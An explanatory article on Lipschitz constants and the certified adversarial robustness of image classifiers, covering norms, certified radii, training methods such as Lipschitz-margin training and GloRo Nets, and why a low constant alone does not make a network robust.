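# Lipschitz Constants and the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks

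## What are adversarial examples and Lipschitz constants?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and changing its pixels by amounts too small to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. A Lipschitz constant (named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz) is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If small changes to a network's input can change its output only slightly, they should not cause mistakes, so researchers often treat a low Lipschitz constant as a sign that a network resists adversarial examples.

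### Classifiers and how to fool them

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. CIFAR-10, for example, is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns these into ten scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. It is positive when the prediction is right, and an attacker succeeds by making it negative.

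Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem, searching for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network assign a given wrong label to x + r, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. This found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, they show a set of correctly recognised pictures that the network labels "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

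Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced it to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and a network's accuracy on noisy images is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who searches for a harmful direction.

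### Norms and radii

A norm measures the size of a change. Let δ be the list of changes to the 3,072 values. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Adding 0.01 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 for both norms. A small ℓ∞ limit therefore allows only faint changes, though to every value, while an ℓ2 limit also lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels.

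The limit is called the perturbation radius, ε, and researchers have settled on a few values for it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Work that proves robustness from Lipschitz bounds mostly uses 36/255 in ℓ2, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The same paper gives 1 as the common ℓ2 radius for randomized smoothing, a rival method that averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image.

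| Norm | Radius ε | Typical use | What it allows per colour value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | attacks on CIFAR-10 | up to 8 brightness steps, everywhere at once |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | attacks on ImageNet | up to 4 steps, everywhere at once |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | attacks on CIFAR-10 | 2.3 steps if spread evenly |
| ℓ2 | 36/255 (about 0.14) | Lipschitz-based proofs on CIFAR-10 | 0.65 steps if spread evenly |
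| ℓ2 | 1 | randomized smoothing on ImageNet | 0.66 steps if spread evenly, at 224 × 224 pixels |

The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is still used because of a conversion in a 2018 paper. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* set the volume of its ℓ2 ball to roughly match that of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, using ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR image. Counting all 3,072 colour values would have given about 63/255.

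These radii are not interchangeable. An attacker allowed 8/255 in ℓ∞ can change every value by that much, which gives a total change of ℓ2 length about 1.74, twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A network can do very well at one of these radii and very badly at the other. All of the radii are kept small so that the true label should stay the same under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker could also rotate the picture or shift its colours.

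### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within ε. There are infinitely many such changes, so they can't all be tested, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

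From above, they attack. If an attack turns up a change that flips the label, the image is certainly not robust. If the attack fails, either the image is robust or the attack was poor, so accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. From below, they prove. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within ε alters the prediction. An image without a proof may still be robust. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, put the ordering in one line:

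certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any given attack

This holds for one network, one norm and one ε at a time. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified robust accuracy at 36/255 in ℓ2, falling to 55.8% at 108/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Among them, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ attack has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. A better attack could lower the 75.28%, but no attack can lower the 81.7% because it is certified. The two figures use different norms and radii, so they don't show which network is more robust.

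Two common attacks are projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack. PGD repeatedly moves the image a small step in a direction that raises the network's loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) and after each step pulls it back inside the allowed radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), runs four attacks one after another, two of them self-tuning versions of PGD, and an image passes only if all four fail.

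Mądry and colleagues also used the attack as a defence. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training first looks for the perturbation within ε that most raises the loss on each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This is a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss over perturbations and the trainer minimises that maximum over the weights.

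The choice of attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. One cause is very large logits. The computed probability of the correct class then rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. For one CIFAR-10 defence, dividing all the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective, even though this changes no predictions. Robust accuracies from before about 2020 therefore need some care, especially where the only evidence is a single PGD run.

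### Lipschitz constants, global and local

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has one input and one output. Its S-shaped curve climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4. No line through two points of the curve is steeper than that, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 1/4. This means that when x changes by some amount, the output changes by at most a quarter of that amount.

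A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest valid limit on its slope, and a Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that an earlier paper gave the sigmoid's constant as 1. That number is a valid bound, but it is four times the actual constant, 1/4. The two are easy to tell apart for the sigmoid, but for a deep network usually only a bound is available, and it may be far above the constant.

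The constant 1/4 is also global, meaning it holds for all x. Between x = 4 and x = 6, the sigmoid is almost flat, and its local constant there is about 0.018, roughly fourteen times smaller.

For a network f the definition is the same with norms in place of absolute values. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. One has to say which norms. Take the function that simply adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Its constant is about 55 if one measures the input in ℓ2, and 3,072 if one measures it in ℓ∞. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norms is close to meaningless.

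The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function also equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in its domain, provided the domain contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the set of all possible images does. Along the line from x to x′, the output can't change faster than the largest gradient norm, so the total change is at most that norm times the distance. No smaller constant works, because a small enough step from the steepest point, in the steepest direction, changes the output at a rate as close to that norm as we like. For a network with ten logits, the gradient becomes a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel value. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change, which in ℓ2 is the matrix's spectral norm. Networks that use the common ReLU function, max(0, x), have kinks where no derivative exists,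 but the derivatives on either side of a kink can be used instead.

A network's local constant, like the sigmoid's, is the largest gradient norm over a small region around one input, here an image. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), for instance, uses the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε as the region, which is the set of inputs an ℓ∞ attacker can reach. The global constant also has to cover every other input, including static that looks nothing like a photograph.

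*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on provably robust networks, notes that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers (the core of transformer models). Networks differ in how large the constant is and whether anyone knows its value. The constant applies to the logits, not the predicted label, because the label jumps from "frog" to "truck" at the boundary between the two classes, and a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

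### How the constant became a proxy for robustness

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also linked them to Lipschitz constants. After showing that tiny changes to an image can produce large changes in the output, they bounded how unstable a network could be by multiplying together a Lipschitz bound for each layer. For AlexNet, they list bounds ranging from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. They don't print the product, but the eight numbers multiply to roughly 793,000, with the network's normalisation layers left out. A bound that large would allow a change of length 0.01 in the image to shift the logits by almost 8,000, so it rules out practically nothing.

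They wrote that large bounds do not by themselves mean that adversarial examples exist, but that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". The bound has to be small relative to the margin, although the quoted sentence doesn't say so. They also suggested penalising the layer bounds during training to improve performance on new data, but didn't mention resisting attacks.

Others soon made robustness their goal. *Parseval Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to train networks to resist adversarial examples by controlling the norms of their layers. The idea is now common, though often stated more briefly than in the original. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) says that a smaller constant makes mappings smoother and therefore more robust to adversarial perturbations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) aims to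 minimize L to maximize robustness, but acknowledges that accuracy may fall. The claim to test here is that a small Lipschitz constant makes a network robust.

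## What does a Lipschitz bound prove about a prediction?

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the logits can change, and the margin is how far they have to change before the prediction flips. Dividing the margin by the bound gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. Researchers call this distance a certificate or certified radius.

### Two classes

Take a classifier with a single output f(x), which predicts "frog" when f(x) is positive and "truck" when it is negative. Let K be a Lipschitz bound for f, with changes to the image measured in ℓ2. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the output moves by at most K · ‖δ‖. To flip the label, the attacker has to move it at least as far as zero, which is a distance of |f(x)|. So the prediction cannot change for any δ shorter than

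|f(x)| / K

This is a lower bound on the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where f is zero. It equals the true distance only if f changes at the full rate K along the entire shortest path to the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes signed distance classifiers, which are designed to output the distance to the boundary, so that the certificate equals the length of the smallest successful attack. For most other networks, the certificate is smaller than the true distance.

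### Several classes

With ten logits, the attacker can close the margin from both ends, by lowering the top logit and raising a rival. Suppose K is an ℓ2 bound for the whole vector of logits. If the top logit changes by a and the rival by b, then √(a² + b²) is at most K · ‖δ‖, since changes in the other eight logits only use up some of the allowance. The margin between the two shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. For a given a² + b², that sum is largest when the two changes are equal, at K · ‖δ‖/√2 each, and it then comes to √2 · K · ‖δ‖. So the difference between any two logits is √2 · K-Lipschitz, and the prediction cannot change for any δ shorter than

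r = margin / (√2 · K)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor √2 applies to the ℓ2 norm. In ℓ∞ it becomes 2, because both logits can then change by the full K · ‖δ‖. It is also 2 in ℓ2 if we know only that each logit separately is K-Lipschitz, as in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021).

Suppose a network gives a picture of a frog a logit of 3.0 for "frog" and 1.6 for the next-highest class, so the margin is 1.4. If K = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. If K = 10, it is about 0.099. At the usual radius of 36/255, about 0.141, the prediction is therefore certified with K = 1 but not with K = 10. A certificate at that radius requires a margin over 2.0 if K = 10, and over 0.2 if K = 1.

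The distance over which a Lipschitz bound proves a prediction stable depends on both the margin and the bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares an ordinary network, a ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but it drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance, even though this radius implies a margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

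### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The √2 · K form covers the worst case, in which two logits move in opposite directions as fast as K allows. Often they move together instead. For example, a change that makes a picture look more like an animal may raise both the "cat" and "dog" logits, leaving the difference between them almost unchanged.

A tighter certificate therefore uses a separate bound K_cj for the difference between the predicted class c and each rival j. With z for the logits, the radius is

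r = the smallest value of (z_c − z_j) / K_cj over all rivals j

The class that attains this minimum may not be the runner-up, because the gap to a class with an even lower logit may be able to shrink faster as the input changes.

These pair constants are easy to compute if the last layer is linear. That layer has one row of weights per class, and each logit is the product of its row with the features from the earlier layers. If K_f is a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers and w_c and w_j are the rows for classes c and j, then K_cj = K_f · ‖w_c − w_j‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues give this as an alternative to their first formula and use it in their experiments. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) applies it to networks whose earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz, so K_f = 1 and K_cj = ‖w_c − w_j‖.

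Suppose K_f = 1 and the last layer of a two-class network has the rows (3, 1) for "cat" and (3, 0) for "dog". The rows differ by (0, 1), which has length 1, so a margin of 1.4 gives a radius of 1.4. The spectral norm of the whole matrix is about 4.3, so the general formula gives a radius of only 0.23 for the same network and image. The pair form never gives a smaller radius than the general formula when both use the same K_f, because the length of w_c − w_j is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer.

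### Local constants

The proof needs a limit on the slope only between the image and the perturbed image, so a local constant will do. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, worked this out. Let K_cj(x, R) be the largest gradient norm of z_c − z_j anywhere within a distance R of the image x. For any R, the prediction is then stable up to the smaller of two numbers:

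- R itself
- the smallest value of (z_c − z_j) / K_cj(x, R) over all rivals j

The radius is capped at R because the local Lipschitz constant limits the slope only inside the ball of radius R. A larger ball raises the cap but may also have a larger constant. For example, there might be one rival class and a margin of 1.4. If the constant is 2 within R = 0.3, dividing the margin by the constant gives 0.7, which is capped at 0.3. If the constant is 2.5 within R = 0.5, the division gives 0.56, which is capped at 0.5. If the constant is 7 within R = 1, the result is 0.2. We can use whichever R gives the largest radius, which here is 0.5.

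Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions alone would determine its global constant, so that constant would give poor certificates even for images far from any transition. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones. However, they derived these bounds only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

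In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved that if local constants certify a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points at radius ε, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them all at the same radius. Points with different certified labels must be more than 2ε apart, so they construct this classifier by drawing the boundary midway between them and letting the output grow in proportion to the distance from it. The resulting function has the same slope everywhere, with no sharp transitions. The theorem doesn't help with a network that has already been trained, and Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find such a classifier.

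### What exactly has one proved?

The certificate proves that the prediction is the same for every input within the radius, so no attack or random noise of that size can change it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It does not prove that the prediction is correct. Someone using the network doesn't know the correct class, so in practice the margin in the formula is the highest logit minus the second-highest, and a wrong prediction with a large margin is also certified.

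On hard tasks, Lipschitz bounds often certify wrong predictions. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a small CIFAR-10 network with 57.7% clean accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. In exact arithmetic, 46.1% of the test images had a certificate, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. For about one test image in ten, the certificate therefore proved that no perturbation within that radius could change the wrong label.

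The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may or may not be robust. In Murray's test, attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4% of the images. Another 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

Much of the gap can come from K, because a loose bound shrinks the certified radius without changing the network's robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this on a small network with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median length of the attacks they found was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Nearly all of this difference came from the looseness of their bound, which they estimated was 40 times the network's global Lipschitz constant. The difference between global and local constants accounted for a factor of only 1.13, and the difference between local constants and actual attacks for another 1.82. These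 factors are rough because the constants behind them are the steepest gradients that a search found.

Even exact constants would leave some of the gap. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) considers piecewise-linear networks, which include all ReLU networks. The points at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary lie on a circular arc, but the region that a global constant can certify at ε has straight edges. The two can't match, so some robust points are not certified. The paper proves that local constants don't solve this problem. For a linear classifier, however, Hein and Andriushchenko's formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

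All of this requires that K is an upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in Leino and colleagues' published code. They took a non-robust digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This makes no meaningful difference to the true Lipschitz constants, but the code computed tiny ones. It then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

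The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, so a strict certificate needs an allowance for rounding error. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, a worst-case allowance cut the share of certified images from 46.1% to 18.9%. However, a search found no test image whose certificate at 0.141 failed because of rounding.

### Training for the certificate

Ordinary training losses fall as the margin grows, but they don't include K. Two methods include the whole certificate in the loss, so they train the network for certified robustness as well as accuracy.

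In Lipschitz-margin training, a method from Tsuzuku and colleagues, the user chooses a target radius c. At each training step, the algorithm computes K from the current weights, adds √2 · c · K to every logit except the correct one, and then computes the usual loss. In the frog example, with c = 0.141 and K = 10, the runner-up's logit rises from 1.6 to 3.6. That is above the frog's 3.0, so the image counts as misclassified in the loss. Training can fix this by widening the margin or lowering K, and because K is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can do both. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same output, which makes it perfectly stable but unable to classify.

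On their small network, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The new radius exceeds the median distance an attack needed to fool the ordinary network, so a tighter bound alone can't explain the gain, and the network itself must have become more robust. The bound also tightened, to about 1.4 times the estimated constant. For a 16-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, the median certified radius was only about 0.029. Its accuracy against an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 still rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, while its clean accuracy fell by about two points.

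Leino and colleagues' networks, GloRo Nets (short for "globally robust"), have an extra output that stands for "not certified". Its logit is the highest value that any rival could reach within ε if the predicted class's logit stayed put and the rival made up the whole possible change in their difference:

z_extra = the largest value of z_j + ε · K_cj over all rivals j

If the extra logit is the highest, the network abstains. Otherwise, the predicted class leads every rival by more than ε · K_cj, which is the pair certificate at radius ε. With ε = 0.141 and √2 · K in place of K_cj, the frog picture gets an extra logit of 1.8 when K = 1, and the network answers "frog". When K = 10, the extra logit is 3.6 and the network abstains. Training is ordinary classification with one more class that is never the right answer, so the loss penalises both mistakes and missing certificates. The extra logit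 depends only on the most threatening rival, whereas Lipschitz-margin training raises all the wrong logits and so also pushes away classes that were never close.

Even after such training, a loose bound lowers certified accuracy. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Leino and colleagues had a bound of 15.8, while the steepest slope they could find was 11.0. If they could prove that 11.0 was the true constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64% with no change to the network.

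Later work has mostly changed which images and rival classes training focuses on. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) adds a term to the loss that rewards the certified radius directly, because a wider logit margin may not move the decision boundary away from the image if the network is steep there. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a more recent loss, logit annealing, that puts less weight on images whose margin is already large, leaving more of the network's capacity for the rest. Networks with K fixed at 1 also need losses like these, because training that ignores the margin leaves them with certified radii that are valid but close to zero.

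## Why can a network with a low Lipschitz constant still be fooled?

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, dividing all the logits by it reduces the constant to 1. The new network makes the same mistakes as the old one, including on adversarial examples. A low constant therefore protects a prediction only if several other conditions also hold.

### Scale

Any network can be rescaled to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its predictions, as Béthune and colleagues explain in *Pay attention to your loss*. Let g be a network with Lipschitz constant L, and let f be g divided by L. Dividing the outputs by L also divides every slope by L, so the steepest slope of f is 1. The logits all shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, and f and g give every image the same label. They therefore have the same clean accuracy, decision boundary and adversarial examples.

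Suppose a network has one output, positive for "frog" and negative for "truck", and a Lipschitz constant L of 100. If its output for a certain picture is 50, the certified radius is 50/100 = 0.5. Dividing the network's output by 100 reduces L to 1 and the output to 0.5, so the radius is still 0.5. A second network, also with L = 1, has an output of only 0.01 for the same picture. Its certified radius is 0.01, and if the output falls at the full rate, a change barely larger than that switches the label from frog to truck. For changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.141), the usual radius, the first network's label is guaranteed to stay the same even with L = 100, but the second network's label may change.

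Béthune and colleagues compare changing the Lipschitz constant L to a change of units. The constant gives little information about robustness without the margin.

People often rescale logits for other reasons. Temperature scaling, a common example, divides all the logits by a number T, chosen on held-out data to make the network's stated confidence match how often it is right. As Chiron and colleagues point out, this divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by T, so the certified radius stays the same. With T = 2, the constant halves but the network is no more robust.

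The same problem can affect research that treats a low constant as the goal. In *The robust way to stack and bag*, Tholeti and Kalyani (2022) combined several networks to lower the local constant. Their three CIFAR-10 networks had measured local constants of 17 to 19 and accuracies of 11% to 12.5% under a small PGD attack. A weighted average of their outputs had a constant of 8.3, but its accuracy under attack was only 13.5%. The paper doesn't report margins, but averaging the outputs of networks that disagree can shrink the margin as well as the constant.

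The other method feeds the networks' outputs into an additional small network. For n networks with equal Lipschitz constants, the rule is that the small network's constant should be at most 1/√n. Dividing the small network's outputs by a large enough number would satisfy this rule without changing any predictions. On handwritten digits, the method raised accuracy under attack from 87.4% for the best single network to 94.5%. However, the combined network had a higher local Lipschitz constant than the single network, 3.3 against 2.5.

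### The shape of the decision boundary

Rescaling a network's outputs does not move its decision boundary. 1-Lipschitz networks can have any decision boundary, so theirs are not necessarily simpler than those of other networks.

For any two-class classifier, let f(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on the frog side and negative on the truck side. If x moves by a distance t without crossing the boundary, its distance to the boundary changes by at most t. If it does cross, the straight path between the start and end points passes through the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most t. Either way f changes by at most t, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the same labels as the original classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove this for two classes and extend it to any number of classes.

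A Lipschitz constraint limits a network's output near the decision boundary, but it doesn't keep the boundary away from the images. For example, a 1-Lipschitz function with one output can be at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* describes the constraint as "not a constraint on the shape of the boundary", only on the slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that even a linear classifier's certificates, which are exact, are tiny if the boundary runs close to the data.

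In practice, 1-Lipschitz networks can learn very complicated boundaries. Béthune and colleagues trained one to fit the outline of a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve that is almost a fractal. They trained another on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so the network could only learn them by memorising the images. With three layers and a Lipschitz bound of 1.002, it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images. On new images its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing, and its robust accuracy was zero.

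They ran this experiment with two training losses. Both networks had the same architecture and the same bound of 1.002, and they learned the random labels about equally well:

| Training loss | Accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy at 36/255 | Robust accuracy at 72/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy (the usual loss) | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| A loss that rewards wide margins | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

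The robust accuracies are also for the training images. A network can be robust even on meaningless labels because the photographs in this collection lie far apart. A boundary midway between each picture and the nearest one with a different label leaves some room around both. Whether a network's boundary leaves that room depends on its training and can't be determined from the Lipschitz bound.

Some researchers worry, conversely, that a small constant makes a network too rigid to fit the data. This is a real limitation when the network predicts numbers. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) gives the example of 1/x between 0.5 and 1, which no 1-Lipschitz function can fit well because its slope reaches 4 in magnitude. A classifier, however, only needs the right logit to be the highest, and scaling all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't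 change which one that is.

### Smooth but wrong

Any function that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible. A network that answers "frog" for every picture is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equal numbers of each class, and no attack can lower its accuracy. Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, so making a network smoother doesn't help if it then misclassifies too many unaltered images.

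Large certificates don't solve this problem by themselves. Béthune and colleagues score a two-class 1-Lipschitz function by averaging its certificates, counting each one as positive where the predicted label is right and negative where it is wrong. They prove that the function with the highest possible score can be barely more accurate than random guessing, even though the score seems a sensible target for training.

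Their example has 40 points on a line, with class A at 0, 4, 8, ..., 76 and class B at 3, 7, 11, ..., 79. The function should be negative on A and positive on B. Each B point is 3 to the right of an A point, so a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 3 between them, and the score is highest when it rises by 3 in all 20 pairs. The next A point is 1 further right, so the function can fall by at most 1 before rising by 3 again. It therefore climbs by at least 2 from each pair to the next. It ends up negative on both classes at the far left and positive on both at the far right, so about half of the labels are wrong.

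Such a function gets at most 22 of the 40 points right, or 55%. (The paper gives 52.5%, which leaves out functions that dip back below zero between two pairs.) With more pairs, the best possible accuracy approaches 50%. Yet the signed distance to a boundary drawn midway between neighbouring points is a 1-Lipschitz function that gets all 40 points right, with a certificate of at least 0.5 at each. Its average is only 0.55, while the function that is wrong on almost half the points scores 1.5, because each pair adds 3 to the total even if one of its labels is wrong.

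A milder version of this happens in ordinary training. Chiron and colleagues trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different fixed Lipschitz bounds, all in ℓ2:

| Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
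| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

The network with a bound of 1 loses the least accuracy to the attack, about 16 percentage points, but its accuracy before the attack is only 63.1%. The network with a bound of 4 loses about 26 points but is still more accurate under attack, at 51.8%. Dividing its logits by 4 would give a 1-Lipschitz network with the same 51.8%, so a bound of 1 doesn't force the first network's lower accuracy. That accuracy is lower because the training loss depends on the size of the logits, so a tight limit on them changes which network the training finds. An adversarially trained network with no Lipschitz bound did better than all of these, with 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under the same attack.

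### The wrong norm

A low Lipschitz constant in one norm limits how much the output can change when the input changes by a small amount in that norm, but an attacker may use a different norm. For example, the function that adds up the values of a CIFAR-10 image has a constant of about 55 in ℓ2 and 3,072 in ℓ∞. Dividing the function by its ℓ2 constant makes it 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 but reduces its ℓ∞ constant only to about 55.

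In the worst case, changing each of d values by at most ε produces a total change of ℓ2 length √d · ε, so a function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 is at most √d-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of about 0.65 of a brightness step per value, while the standard attack allows eight steps. To cover that attack with an ℓ2 certificate, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of about 2.5 instead of 0.2.

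An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 also covers ℓ2 changes up to 8/255, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. That is less than the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so neither of the usual certificates implies the other.

Liang and Huang measured how much this matters in a published CIFAR-10 network that uses block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), which makes each convolutional layer orthogonal and so keeps its ℓ2 norm to at most 1. The network had 72.2% clean accuracy but only 8.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The best defences of the time kept about 59.5%.

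Liang and Huang take this as a reason to doubt that limiting layer norms makes networks robust. However, the BCOP network was designed for ℓ2, and the attack allowed changes with an ℓ2 norm up to twelve times the usual certified radius, so the network could have failed even if all its certificates were correct. The experiment is good evidence that a small ℓ2 constant gives little protection against ℓ∞ attacks of the usual size, but it can't show how well the network resists the ℓ2 attacks it was designed to resist.

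Most methods for building 1-Lipschitz networks control the spectral norm, and so the ℓ2 constant, but *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that for images the ℓ∞ constant is typically the one of interest. Liang and Huang argue that limiting one norm of a layer serves the same purpose as limiting another, since the norms always stay within a fixed factor of each other. For a layer with n inputs, though, the ℓ∞ norm can be √n times the ℓ2 norm, and n is often in the thousands.

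### Changes that alter the true label

If a permitted change to an image turns a 3 into a 5, the network's prediction should change too, so a stable prediction isn't always a good one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images altered so that people put them in a different class but the network's label stays the same. They call these invariance adversarial examples.

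They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. This is a large radius, since a change of 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to resemble it as closely as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

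Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network proven to be at least 87% accurate at this radius. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but its labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time, no better than chance. The proof was correct, but both it and a Lipschitz certificate rely on the assumption that the original label is still right.

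Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on these images. At a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new human label for 33% of the images that people had relabelled, while a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it for none. The samples are small, but every robust network they tested did worse than the ordinary one.

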